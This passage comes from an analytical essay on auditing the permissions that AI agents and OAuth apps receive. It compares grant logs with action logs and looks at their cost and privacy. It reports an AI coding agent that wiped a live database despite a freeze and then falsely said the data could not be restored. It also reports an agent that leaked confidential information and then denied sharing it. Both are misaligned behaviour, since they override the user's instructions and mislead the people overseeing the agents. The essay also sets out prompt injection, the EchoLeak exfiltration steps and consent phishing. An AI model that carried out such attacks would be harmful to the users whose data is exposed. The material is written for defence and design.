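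These accounts mention the AI tool but not its permissions, which is too little to reconstruct its grant entry. A log of each loosened permission, with the date and the approver's name, would have given Binance's security staff a list to review. Binance would have had good reason to keep such a log internal, because the attackers used their first break-in to find out who was responsible for what, and they could have learned that from a public log without breaking in.

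### The chance of detection and the cost of delay

For a log to expose misuse, the grant has to reach the log, someone has to read the entry, and the reader has to see that it is wrong. The chance of detection is the product of these three chances:

```
P(detected) = P(logged) × P(read, if logged) × P(recognised as wrong, if read)
```

Until then, harm accumulates. If it does so at a steady rate, the harm done before detection is the rate multiplied by the delay. The delay includes the time until the entry appears in the log, the time until someone reads it, and the time until services stop accepting the credential. Misuse that nobody detects continues until something else ends it, such as the credential's expiry. This gives

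```
expected harm = rate × [ P(detected) × delay + (1 − P(detected)) × time to expiry ]
```

The loss from the forged credential in the name of Ana's employer can be estimated using illustrative numbers. The intruder charges €2,000 of hotel bookings a day to the employer, and the credential lasts 30 days. There is a 90% chance that the intruder has to log the credential, an 80% chance that the employer's monitor reads the entry, and a 95% chance that the employer recognises it as false. The chance of detection is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 68%. If detection and revocation take two days, the expected loss is €2,000 × (0.684 × 2 + 0.316 × 30), or about €21,700. The table compares this with some alternatives, assuming nobody notices the fraud in any other way.

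| Case | Chance of detection | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| No log | 0% | €60,000 |
| Log as described | 68% | €21,700 |
| Detection and revocation take one hour instead of two days | 68% | €19,000 |
| The employer reads every entry | 86% | €12,100 |
| The credential lasts 7 days instead of 30 | 68% | €7,200 |

With these numbers, most of the remaining loss comes from forgeries that nobody detects, so faster detection helps little. Shortening the credential's life helps most. Even without a log, it would reduce the loss considerably, to at most €14,000.

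The 90% figure applies only if the intruder chooses hotels at random. An intruder who knows which hotels accept unlogged credentials will go to those, and the chance of detection could then fall close to zero even if most hotels enforce the rule.

The steady rate is also a simplification. In the Binance case, the attackers controlled the developers' systems for nine days before they stole anything, and then took the XRP in four minutes. Detecting them during those nine days could have prevented the whole loss, but an hour after the theft began, it would have been too late for much of it. A log that takes a day to publish an entry can help catch attackers during a long preparation, but it is too slow to stop a theft that takes minutes.

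The chance of recognising an entry as wrong varies most between the classes of misuse. An employer nearly always recognises a grant it never made, but is less likely to notice that a real grant is too broad. If it notices three times in ten, and the other two chances stay the same, the chance of detection drops from 68% to about 22%. For a stolen credential or the harmful use of a valid grant, the entry itself is correct, so the chance of detection is zero, even if every service enforced the log and every principal read it daily.

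### Valid grants and harmful acts

Suppose Ana's agent is comparing hotels in Lisbon and opens a page where the hotel's owner has hidden an instruction telling any AI agent to book the €580 suite at the non-refundable rate. A language model receives its user's instructions and the contents of web pages as one stream of text, and it sometimes follows instructions from the pages. Planting such instructions is called *prompt injection*. Ana's agent follows the hidden instruction and charges the right card, for a hotel, below the €600 limit and before the expiry date. The bank compares the charge with the grant and correctly approves it.

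*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection as a form of the *confused deputy* problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. The review, which draws on 89 sources, distinguishes the network of who gave authority to whom from the network of where the information that influenced the agent came from. A service needs both to decide whether an action is legitimate, because the first determines what the agent may do and the second determines whether the text that prompted the action came from a source entitled to prompt it. A grant log records only the first, so it would miss the hotel owner, who neither gave nor received authority and appears only in the second.

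The grant record would contain the same entry whether the agent made a mistake or the company behind it acted in bad faith. For example, the agent might misread the conference dates and book the wrong week, or the company might steer Ana to hotels that pay it a commission.

Certificate Transparency (CT) has the same gap, since it doesn't reveal whether a shop with a valid certificate is fraudulent. The gap matters less for CT because a certificate only has to identify a site. People give agents authority so that the agents will act, and most of what can go wrong is in the actions. In two cases from 2025, the grant entry would have revealed little.

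In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent not to change anything without permission. The agent nevertheless ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. It also reported that the data could not be restored, which turned out to be false, and Lemkin recovered the records. There was no attacker. Judging by what the agent was able to do, a grant entry for the project would have looked roughly like this:

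```
issuer          Replit
principal       Jason Lemkin
agent           Replit's coding agent
operation       read, write, run commands
resource        the project's code and its live database
valid until     withdrawn
```

All of this would have been true before, during and after the deletion. The freeze would have been missing because Lemkin announced it in his conversation with the agent, which did not change the agent's database permissions. If he had been able to declare the freeze by withdrawing the agent's permission to write, the database would have refused the command, and the grant log would have held a dated revocation. An action log would have contained the destructive command, which someone restoring the data needs to see. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones, which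 amounts to a narrower default grant.

EchoLeak, which the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, involved prompt injection. It was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their mail, documents and chats. The researchers showed that an attacker could proceed as follows:

1. The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking e-mail that contains instructions for the assistant.
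2. The employee later asks Copilot a question on a related subject, and Copilot retrieves the e-mail along with internal documents.
3. Following the attacker's instructions, Copilot puts confidential text from its sources into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's browser loads the image automatically, and in doing so sends the confidential text to the attacker.

EchoLeak didn't require the employee to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that it had affected no customers, so EchoLeak is evidence of what an injected agent can do with its permissions, not of damage done. The grant entry would have named the employee or the employer as the principal, Copilot as the agent, and reading the employee's mail, documents and chats as the scope. Copilot did read them, as it was supposed to. The leak combined this permission to read with an ordinary feature of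 web pages, so the entry would have contained no permission to send documents to outsiders.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for restricting agents, points out that reading a document and disclosing its contents need separate permissions. A system can apply that distinction only if it tracks where the contents go, which a record of grants does not show. An action log would have exposed EchoLeak only if it included Copilot's full answer, including the image's address. An entry reading "Copilot answered a question" would have looked normal.

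Burls acknowledges this limit in the draft. Each credential lists the operations that an agent may perform, but the party requesting the credential declares that list. The draft therefore forbids relying parties to treat a declared scope as evidence that the agent stayed within it. Checking a credential establishes that the named authority issued it and that the log contains it. "It does not establish what the agent subsequently did", Burls writes. The draft also provides no mechanism for restricting the agent to its declared scope. A bank that enforces Ana's €600 limit can at least guarantee that the agent will not exceed it, but the bank still can't tell a good €580 charge from a bad one.

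### Does a logged grant show who accepted the risk?

One defence of grant logs is that they establish who is responsible even when they can't reveal misuse. In a dispute over whether Ana granted €600 or €6,000, for example, the log entry is strong evidence.

A signed entry in a record of grants would prove that someone approved a scope, but not that they understood what could go wrong within it. Lemkin's grant would have shown that the agent had write access to a live database, but Replit did not yet separate development databases from live ones automatically, so Lemkin had not chosen that access over a safer default. An employer that switched on Copilot before June 2025 could not have known about the EchoLeak vulnerability. The company that designed the agent or set the defaults was often in a better position to understand the risk, and naming the user as the principal could shift blame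 away from that company.

The argument is stronger inside an organisation. A month after the theft, Yi He acknowledged that Binance had loosened permissions. Dated, signed entries would have shown which permissions changed, who approved each change and whether anyone had reviewed it. The approvers would also have known in advance that their names would be attached.

Surapani and colleagues set a higher standard for accountability, under which people can trace every consequential action to a human principal, check it against what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. A grant log identifies the principal and what they delegated. But Ana needs a record of the €580 charge to contest it, and a record of what the agent read to show that the hotel's web page caused it.

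### Narrower grants

If the log doesn't record what happens within a grant, one remedy is to make grants smaller. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) discusses an agent that books a holiday, like Ana's. A user could paste card details into the agent's instructions and ask it to keep to a budget, but the budget would then hold only if the model obeyed. The paper proposes authorising the agent to buy from specific booking services, which store the card securely and enforce a spending limit. The user could state permissions in ordinary language, and software would translate them into precise rules that services can enforce and auditors can inspect.

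If Ana's card has a limit of €5,000, an agent with the full card number could lose her all of it. Under the grant in the log, a malicious hotel page can cost her at most €600 through this agent, however persuasive its hidden text.

Keeping grants small helps the log reveal some misuse, because a grant without a spending limit stands out once people expect one. Binance's Agent OS, which lets AI agents trade on users' accounts, has no built-in loss limits and leaves users to set limits on subaccounts, according to OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's database of AI incidents. A monitor could warn a user that a trading agent's grant has no limit before the agent makes a bad trade. But it would miss a trade within the limit that loses half the money.

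Limits work well for money because small losses add up, and a service can stop the total at a chosen point. Other kinds of harm don't build up this way. Replit's agent needed one command to wipe a database, and EchoLeak needed one answer to leak a secret. A limit of a hundred operations a day would have stopped neither. An expiry date would have helped only if it had happened to fall before the harmful act, since both agents were still doing the work their permissions were for.

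Limits on separate grants can also add up to more than the principal intended. If Ana gives five agents €600 each, she has put €3,000 at risk, though each entry shows only €600. A monitor that collects all her grants could add up the amounts. Combinations of different permissions are harder to judge. Reading confidential mail and loading images from the web may each be harmless, but together they made EchoLeak possible. Surapani and colleagues name limits on combined actions as one of the field's two main unsolved problems, along with enforcing permissions while an agent is running.

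The most serious difficulty is that people often can't say in advance what an agent will need. Zhou and Zhang explain that users usually specify a goal and leave the agent to choose the steps, some of which depend on the results of earlier ones. Ana's goal is to get to Lisbon for the conference. If a strike grounds her flight, the agent may have to book a train, which the scope "airlines and hotels only" forbids. If the conference hotel takes bookings only by e-mail, the agent needs permission to send e-mail, which Ana never considered granting.

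Ana could write a broader grant that covers any transport and lets the agent send mail. The agent could then deal with a strike while she sleeps, but a malicious web page could also misuse the agent in more ways. Many principals would probably choose the broader grant, because they notice every interruption but rarely notice misuse. The choice is harder with coding agents. An agent that repairs software may need to read any file, install packages and run arbitrary commands, and a scope that allows arbitrary commands excludes very little.

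Software could instead write the scope for each task. Zhou and Zhang describe several research systems that do this. MiniScope selects permissions that cover the plan an agent proposes. DRIFT predicts the sequence of operations and the constraints on each, and can revise them as the task proceeds. These methods can produce much narrower grants than a person would have the patience to write, but they depend on the software interpreting the task correctly. Revision adds a risk, because if the strike notice on an airline's website can lead the software to allow train tickets, a false notice on a malicious website might too. Zhou and Zhang therefore argue that information an agent finds may inform a decision about permissions but must not grant any by itself. The software then has to judge which sources to trust, and for what, and it may be wrong.

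The remaining option is to keep the grant narrow and have the agent ask Ana whenever it needs more. Nelson's one-off receipts work this way, as does SUDP, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey. In SUDP, the user approves a standard description of one operation, and a separate program that holds the credentials carries out exactly that operation. Asking Ana could have stopped the hotel owner's trick if she had read the request and wondered why the agent had chosen a non-refundable suite. This approach also makes a stolen credential less useful, because the agent never holds a reusable one.

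But each approval is itself a grant, so the log has to record it. Narrower grants produce more entries, and each entry contains more detail about what the agent is doing. Ana's original card grant produced one entry, with no hotel, flight or price. If she approved every purchase separately, the log would list the airline, the hotel, the dates and the amount of each payment. The grant log would then be an action log of everything she had approved, and if it were public, anyone could read her itinerary.

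## What more would logging every action cost and expose?

An action log would have recorded Ana's hotel charge and the command that wiped Jason Lemkin's database, both of which a grant log misses. Whether an action log is worth keeping depends on what it would cost to run and what it would reveal about the people whose agents it covers.

### Entries per day

The size of each log follows from two products:

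```
action entries per day = agents × actions per agent per day
grant entries per day  = agents × (new grants + revocations) per agent per day
```

An action here is a tool call, which Surapani and colleagues define as any request by a model that makes an outside system read, write, compute, send or retrieve something. Looking up a calendar entry and charging a card both count.

Coding agents typically make tens of tool calls in a session. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa et al., 2026) reports an average of 45.6 calls across 635,886 sessions of the agents that GitHub runs for software projects. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob et al., 2026) recorded 43 developers' sessions with Claude Code and Codex. The mean was 101 calls but the median was only 25, because 1% of sessions made more than 1,400. Over the eight-month study, each developer's agents averaged about 42 calls a day. Counts vary more for other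 uses. OpenClaw, a general-purpose personal agent, made 22 calls per session in the traces behind *TraceDance* (2026), and sessions run by curators of biological data at a workshop described in *Agents for Everyone* (2026) had about 38. A question-answering agent in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) ran only 2.6 web searches per session.

Fifty actions a day is therefore a reasonable figure for an agent in regular use. If we assume that each agent receives two new grants a month and that principals revoke half of them early, each agent adds three entries a month to the grant log, or 0.1 a day. A million agents would then produce 50 million action entries and 100,000 grant entries a day, a ratio of 500 to 1. The action log would grow five times as fast as Let's Encrypt was issuing certificates in late 2025, and the grant log would grow a hundredth as fast as Let's Encrypt was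 issuing them.

The ratio of action entries to grant entries depends heavily on how principals grant authority. It falls towards 1 if they approve each action separately. It also gets close to 1 under Sharif's Agent PKI if agents run all day, because half-hourly renewals add 48 log entries a day per agent.

### Storage, proofs and reading time

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) measured 272 bytes per action for a plain log and 512 bytes for a structured, tamper-evident one in simulated workloads. Real logs with full contents are larger. The GitHub sessions, including prompts and results, take up 63 GB for 28.5 million tool calls, or about 2,200 bytes per call. The table assumes 1,000 bytes per grant entry, which leaves room for signatures.

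| A million agents | Grant log | Action log, short records | Action log, full records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries per day | 100,000 | 50 million | 50 million |
| Bytes per entry | 1,000 | 512 | 2,200 |
| Daily download for a monitor that reads everything | 100 MB | 26 GB | 110 GB |
| Storage per year | 37 GB | 9.3 TB | 40 TB |
| Hashes in an inclusion proof after a year | 26 | 35 | 35 |

Storing a log of every action would cost little. At an assumed price of $25 per terabyte per month, 40 TB costs $1,000 a month, or a tenth of a cent per agent. In a small real example from *Soei* (2026), five months of one developer's agent activity fits into a 15 MB tamper-evident ledger. Logging everything the agents read could increase storage by one to two orders of magnitude, according to *Proof of Execution* (2026), but even a hundredfold increase would bring the cost to only about ten cents per agent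 per month.

A second party may also need its own copy, since an agent's operator could alter the only one. *Hearsay* (2026) found that an independent ledger needs at least 1.08 times the space of the agent's own record; the prototype used 2.78 times. Bindschaedler and colleagues instead publish a hash of each batch of 100 actions on a public blockchain, so the operator cannot later swap in a different history. They project fees of $2.30 per 100,000 actions on a low-cost network. Fees for the million agents would total about $1,150 a day, far more than their storage costs, though batches of 1,000 would cut this to $115.

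Proofs stay short in both logs, and recording an action is quick. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of 48 microseconds per action. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports 8.3 milliseconds for a system that also checks each call against a policy before allowing it. Both times are short compared with the seconds a model usually takes to decide on a call.

Reading the log would take the most work. The checking system that Nian and colleagues describe wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, 50 million calls a day would produce about 600,000 false alarms. Spending one minute on each would take 10,000 hours a day, or 1,250 people working eight-hour shifts. Better software would reduce the number of false alarms, but even with one agent, Ana would have 1,500 actions a month to check instead of three grant entries.

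### What an action record must hold

A log can list every action and still lack the details needed to resolve a dispute. Nian and colleagues separate *action coverage*, the fraction of relevant actions that the log records, from *record fidelity*, the fraction of necessary fields that someone can recover for each recorded action. In their example, a log notes every database call but omits the query and the data returned, so an auditor cannot reconstruct what happened despite complete coverage.

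Missing fields also limit which rules anyone can check. Suppose Ana's employer requires human approval for non-refundable bookings. If the log has no field for approval, or none for the refund terms, compliance is "undecidable" for every booking, and logging more bookings does not help. Missing context causes the same problem. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an e-mail, triggers a policy check, changes the text and gets approval for the new version. A record of only the final e-mail would not show whether the agent had worked around the policy.

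Bindschaedler and colleagues propose eight parts for each record: the action the model proposed, the policy checks, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the sources the agent had read, the software versions, and who delegated the task. They leave out the model's written reasoning, partly for privacy. For Ana's hotel room, such a record might look like this:

```
time            2026-12-07 10:02 UTC
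grant id        4f9a61c07be25d13
proposed        book suite, Hotel Exemplo, Lisbon, 10–12 December,
                non-refundable, 580.00 EUR
policy checks   merchant is a hotel: yes; total under 600.00 EUR: yes
approval        none requested
executed        charge 580.00 EUR to payment card 1
effect          accepted; booking reference QX7F2K
sources read    hotel web page (hash of contents); calendar, 10–12 December
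software        booking agent (hash of program)
delegated by    ana@mail.example
```

With this record, Ana could show that the agent had read the hotel's page before it booked the suite, and an investigator with a saved copy of the page could find the hidden instruction. But the record also shows where she will stay and when her home will be empty. Deleting those details would remove much of the evidence she needs to contest the charge.

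Action records also pick up secrets that nobody meant to store. In 45 agent sessions examined in *Soei*, 1,326 raw records contained strings that looked like passwords or access tokens, mostly because agents repeated them in messages or put them into commands. A filter that ran before storage removed every match, but such filters work only on recognisable patterns, so they would miss a sentence about someone's illness.

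A log that keeps only the names of actions, without their contents, can still expose confidential information. In one test in *AgentTell* (2026), an agent used a customer's confidential subscription level to choose which help page to open. It never typed the level into the website, but the site's access log recorded its request for the premium customers' guide. The agent then told the user that it had not shared the plan name.

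### Deleting and hiding the contents

Suppose Ana later asks the travel company to delete the details of her trip. European data protection law, the GDPR, often gives people this right, and it also requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need. The company could simply delete the rows from an ordinary database, but deleting entries from a hash chain would break the chain, and an auditor might not be able to tell a lawful deletion from a cover-up. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict but don't resolve it.

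A common workaround is to keep only hashes in the chain and store the contents elsewhere. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that encrypts each record's contents. When someone asks for erasure, the gateway clears the encrypted contents but keeps the rows, so the chain still verifies. Those rows can still reveal that someone used a particular tool at a particular time, and the gateway holds the master key to everything it has not yet cleared.

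Encryption can also limit what an auditor sees. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the operator derives a key for each batch of actions from a master secret, and a separate key for each action from the batch key. An auditor investigating three actions out of a thousand receives three keys and can read only those actions. But a court that obtains a batch key can read the whole batch. Destroying the key to Ana's booking doesn't erase the record while the batch key survives, because the operator can derive her key again. The operator must destroy the batch key too, and re-encrypt whatever it wants to keep from that batch. The paper leaves open whether this would satisfy the GDPR.

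It is safer never to collect the data. Oswal (2026), in *Separating Disclosure from Authorization*, sorts the fields of each action into three groups before they leave the customer's system:

- Fields that a policy needs and that identify nobody, such as the number of attachments, pass through unchanged.
- Fields that a policy needs but that identify someone pass through in reduced form. An e-mail recipient becomes a domain, which is enough to enforce a rule against writing to outsiders.
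- Fields that no policy needs, such as the subject line, never leave.

Eight of the 19 fields in Oswal's own set are never disclosed in their original form. The log also receives a hash of all the original fields, so anyone who has kept the originals can later prove what they were. This lets the company change which fields it discloses without invalidating old entries.

The reduced fields still reveal sensitive information. Oswal notes that recipients' domains show who an organisation corresponds with over time, and that a call to a specialist medical service suggests something about the patient even without a name. Reduction can also miss identifiers. An early version was supposed to remove them from file paths but left "patient-record-778812" untouched because its rules didn't cover numbers joined to words, so Oswal now drops the last part of every path. Someone who knew roughly when Ana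 was in Lisbon could also guess the details behind Oswal's hash by trying likely combinations of hotel, date and price until one matched. Adding a secret random value before hashing would prevent this.

Reduction can also remove evidence. EchoLeak hid stolen text in the address of an image. If an agent fetched such an address itself, Oswal's method would record the unfamiliar site, which is a useful clue. But it would discard the part of the address after the question mark, where an attacker could put the stolen text. An investigator would then need the customer's own system to have kept the original.

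### What outsiders did with certificate logs

A grant log holds none of these details, but certificate logs have shown that short entries can also help attackers. For *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (2018), Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues obtained certificates in spring 2018 for eleven random subdomains that they had disclosed nowhere else. Outsiders first looked up each name between 73 seconds and about three minutes after it entered the log. For nine of the eleven, the first web connection followed within one to two hours. One machine, on a network known for ignoring abuse complaints, went on to probe 30 ports, the numbered entry points through which a computer offers its services.

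Real names are more informative than random ones. Scheitle and colleagues note that "autodiscover" suggests a Microsoft mail server and "staging" a system under test, which may be less well defended. They also combined common names from the logs with other domains and found 18.8 million working addresses that were new to them. The logs' openness also helped defenders, because a simple search found more than 126,000 likely phishing domains imitating Apple, PayPal and other companies.

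Companies had objected to publishing internal names well before this. Symantec, then a large certificate authority, ran a special log that hid subdomains. In *Certificate Transparency with Privacy*, Eskandarian, Messeri and colleagues (2017) proposed replacing private names with cryptographic commitments, which fix a name without revealing it. Companies could already keep names out of the logs by running a private certificate authority, because browsers exempt its certificates from logging. Eskandarian and colleagues thought this was a poor substitute, because the company has to configure every browser and an intruder who breaks into the private authority can eavesdrop on all the company's traffic.

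Chromium rejects all schemes for hiding the names in certificates, so public certificate logs still show them. A company can avoid listing its servers by getting a wildcard certificate, such as one for *.example.org, but a thief who steals the certificate's key can then impersonate every server it covers.

### What public scopes would reveal

A server name like "staging" only hints at what the server does, whereas a grant entry lists what an agent may do and until when. The invented entries below, all under the domain of Ana's employer, show what a stranger might infer.

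| Entries in the grant log | What a stranger could infer |
|---|---|
| Twelve purchasing agents may order from parts.example, up to €40,000 per order | Who the supplier is, and that an order for €39,000 needs no further approval |
| Agents working for 30 customer-service staff lose their access on the same day | Layoffs, or a change of software |
| An agent may read files at a law firm until 21 December | A merger or lawsuit, and roughly when it will be settled |
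| An agent may change the live customer database, with no expiry date | An agent worth attacking |

The supplier could use the spending limit in its next negotiation. An attacker could search the log for agents with high limits, learn which websites they use, and plant hidden instructions on those sites. If outsiders read grant logs as quickly as they read certificate logs in 2018, they would see a new agent's permissions within minutes, probably long before anyone at the company checked the entry. The entry would stay in the log even after the company revoked the grant.

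A company could avoid some of this exposure by publishing its name, a grant number, and a hash of the scope combined with a secret random value. It would still notice a forged grant, because the number would not match anything in its records. Outsiders could no longer find the agents with the widest permissions, but they also couldn't point out that a grant was too broad. They would still see how many grants the company made and when. For individuals, the name itself is the problem. Messaging apps address this with verifiable random functions, which let people look up a name they know but not list the others.

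### Public and private logs

Most of the exposure comes from publishing a log. Ana's bank already records her hotel charge, and her calendar provider already knows which dates the agent looked up. If the travel company keeps its own action log, that creates another copy for a thief to steal or a court to demand, but the public can't read it. A public grant log contains far less about her, but strangers could learn more from it because they can read all of it.

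| | Public grant log | Private action log | Public action log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries per day for a million agents | 100,000 | 50 million | 50 million |
| Sensitive contents | Banks, suppliers, limits, dates | Recipients, queries, purchases, documents, stray passwords | The same as a private action log |
| Who can read it | Anyone | The operator, and anyone it or a court admits | Anyone |
| Who can act on a bad entry | The principal, who can ask for revocation | The operator or an auditor; the principal only if shown the entry | The principal, but also thieves and competitors |
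| Deletion | Impossible once others have copied an entry | Possible if the operator controls every copy and key | Impossible once others have copied an entry |

GitHub already displays agents' prompts, commands and results on public projects, which is close to a public action log. Richards and colleagues could collect these records from 40,565 projects without asking the developers. This exposure is tolerable partly because the code is also public. Before releasing data from sessions on developers' own computers, Zhu and colleagues removed all the text and replaced the names with pseudonyms. The released data show how often agents called each tool and how long the calls took, but not what the agents did with the tools.

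Keeping an action log private prevents most of the exposure, but people must again trust whoever keeps it. Bindschaedler and colleagues' system can detect changes to recorded actions but does not guarantee that every action reaches the recorder. If the travel company runs the recorder, it could keep an embarrassing booking from being recorded. It would also decide whether Ana sees the entry for her €580 room.

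## What do malicious OAuth consents show about auditing grants?

Companies have kept private records of both grants and actions for years, because their employees use OAuth to connect outside software to company accounts. Attackers abuse these connections by tricking someone into approving a malicious app or by stealing the tokens that a legitimate app already holds. Investigators have published detailed reports on both kinds of attack, and most include what exposed the attacker.

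### How a consent attack works

Most phishing aims at a password. Consent phishing, which Microsoft's *Detect and Remediate Illicit Consent Grants* describes under the name "illicit consent grant", aims at a grant. An attack on Ana could run like this:

1. The attacker registers an app called Conference Planner with Ana's mail provider, which assigns it an ordinary identifier.
2. The attacker sends Ana a link. It opens the provider's real sign-in page, so the web address and the certificate are both correct.
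3. The provider's consent screen asks whether Conference Planner may read her mail and stay connected while she is away.
4. Ana approves, and the provider issues the attacker an access token and a refresh token.
5. The attacker's program downloads her mail through the same interface that legitimate mail apps use.
6. Ana becomes suspicious and changes her password. The tokens usually keep working, because they depend on the grant and not on the password. To cut the attacker off, she has to withdraw the grant.

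The attacker never signs in as Ana, so a second sign-in step, such as a code sent to her phone, doesn't stop the attack either, according to Datadog's *Potential Illicit Consent Grant attack via Azure registered application*.

### Grants that looked wrong

On 3 May 2017, Gmail users began receiving what looked like Google Docs invitations from people they knew. Zdrnja (2017) relayed readers' reports that day in *OAUTH phishing against Google Docs* and noted that the link led to Google's own OAuth service. The attacker had registered an app named "Google Docs" (Gizmodo). When someone approved it, the app sent the same message to that person's contacts. Google's *Protecting you against phishing* (2017) reports that fewer than 0.1% of users were affected, which Threatpost calculated as up to a million people. Google stopped the worm within about an hour and revoked all the access it had gained.

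According to KnowBe4's *Massive Google Doc Phishing Attack Propagated Through Social Engineering*, users who checked their list of connected apps would have found an entry called "Google Docs". Many would have left it alone. Google's records across all accounts would have revealed more. If even 100,000 people approved the app within the hour, Google was recording about 28 grants a second to an outside developer's app named after a Google product.

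Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, used OAuth apps against Microsoft. In late November 2023, the group began guessing passwords and got into an old test account that had no second sign-in step. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) reports that the group then found an old test app that still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems. It created more apps and a new user account to consent to them. Then it used the old test app to give the new ones a role called full_access_as_app, which gives access to mailboxes. The group read mail belonging to senior executives and to security and legal staff, among others, before Microsoft detected it on 12 January 2024, six or seven weeks after the attack began.

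A list of grants would have shown a test app with access to corporate systems, several new apps approved by a new account, and a role that gave access to mailboxes. But Microsoft found the intruders by reviewing activity in Exchange, its mail system. Its guidance after the attack includes a rule that raises an alert whenever an app is granted full_access_as_app, so the alert can arrive before the app opens any mailbox.

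In mid-2025, attackers used phone calls to carry out the same kind of deception as the 2017 worm. They posed as IT support and talked employees through approving an app disguised as Data Loader, a real tool for Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. The app could then query those records with the employee's privileges, according to Microsoft's *Defending SaaS based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026). A list of grants would have included a new, powerful app with a familiar name.

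### Legitimate grants, stolen tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its maker, Salesloft, held tokens that connected Drift to its customers' Salesforce accounts. According to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the intruders used the tokens from 8 to 18 August to export customer records and search them for passwords and keys. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

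One of them was Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites. According to Cloudflare (2025), the intruder first logged in on 12 August, then counted records and checked how many requests the system would tolerate. On 17 August, the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes and deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare reconstructed the attack from the remaining logs. It found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text.

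As with other stolen credentials, Cloudflare's grant to Drift was correct, and the evidence of theft was in the logins and queries. The intruders also used Drift tokens to read mail in a few Google accounts, but the grants limited the damage because the intruders could reach only accounts that someone had connected to Drift. Larsen and colleagues could therefore reassure everyone else.

A public grant log might also have warned Cloudflare of a problem with Drift. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every Drift token. Salesloft asked customers to reconnect the app but didn't mention theft, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Cloudflare saw no reason to think it was affected until the two companies contacted it on 23 August. A monitor reading a public log would have seen hundreds of companies' Drift grants end on 20 August, though this was already three days after the data was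 stolen.

Attackers repeated the method in November 2025 with apps from the software company Gainsight, and in June 2026 with Klue, a service that adds information about competitors to its customers' sales systems. On 11 June, an intruder added code to Klue's integration service that collected customers' tokens. Salesforce noticed suspicious activity and told Klue the next day, according to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026). *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) credits the security company ReliaQuest with noticing first. In both accounts, the way someone was using the tokens revealed the intrusion.

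That use was conspicuous. ReliaQuest's *Threat spotlight integration abused in CRM data theft* describes nearly a thousand queries in 15 minutes. Salesforce returns at most 2,000 records per request, so those queries could fetch almost two million. The scripts also caused spikes in failed requests by querying tables that were too large or that the app had no permission to read. Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026) recommends looking for those failures, because Salesforce logged the thief's activity under the name of the legitimate app, Klue Battlecards.

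FINRA, which oversees US brokers, reports in its *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) that more than a dozen organisations confirmed the Klue theft had affected them. At least five victims were security companies, which presumably knew how to review their grants, but they would have found a correct entry for a supplier they had chosen. Datadog Security Labs, drawing on a victim's report, traces the break-in to a credential that Klue had created for a prototype and never removed. An inventory of Klue's own credentials, with the date each was last used, could have flagged it.

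### Vercel and the AI office suite

The Vercel incident of April 2026 combined an overly broad grant with a stolen token. In June 2025, the start-up Context.ai released AI Office Suite, whose agents could act in a user's other accounts. An employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, signed up with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions. Vercel wasn't a customer of Context.ai, but its Google settings appear to have let the employee make the grant, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026).

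Malware infected Context.ai in about February 2026, according to Trend Micro. In March, Context.ai found a break-in, told one customer and shut down the product. It did not conclude until 19 April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably stolen users' tokens as well. By then, the attacker had taken over a Vercel employee's Google account, used it to reach the employee's Vercel account, and read customers' environment variables, which are settings that often include passwords and keys for other services. Vercel (2026) says the exposure was limited to variables that customers had not marked as sensitive.

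Before the theft, a list of grants would have shown that an AI tool Vercel had not bought had every available permission on a work account. The list would not have included the theft itself. Vercel does not disclose what first exposed the attack, but it found further victims by searching its logs of network requests and of who had read which variables.

Closing the product did not by itself end the grants. Google keeps the record of each grant, so a stolen token can keep working after the company that received it shuts down its servers. Context.ai's statement lists what the company closed in March but doesn't mention revoking its users' tokens.

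| Case | Time to discovery | What exposed it | What a list of grants would have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Docs worm, 2017 | An hour or so | Odd e-mails, which recipients reported | To a user, "Google Docs"; to Google, a flood of grants to an impostor |
| Midnight Blizzard, 2023–24 | Six or seven weeks | Activity in the mail system | New apps, a new approver and a role that opens mailboxes |
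| Drift, 2025 | 12 days from the first theft to revocation | Unusual activity by the Drift app | A correct entry |
| Vercel, 2026 | About a month from Context.ai's discovery of the break-in to its discovery of the token theft | Vercel has not said | An unapproved AI tool with "Allow All" permissions |
| Klue, 2026 | One day | Unusual activity by the Klue app | A correct entry |

### How administrators audit grants

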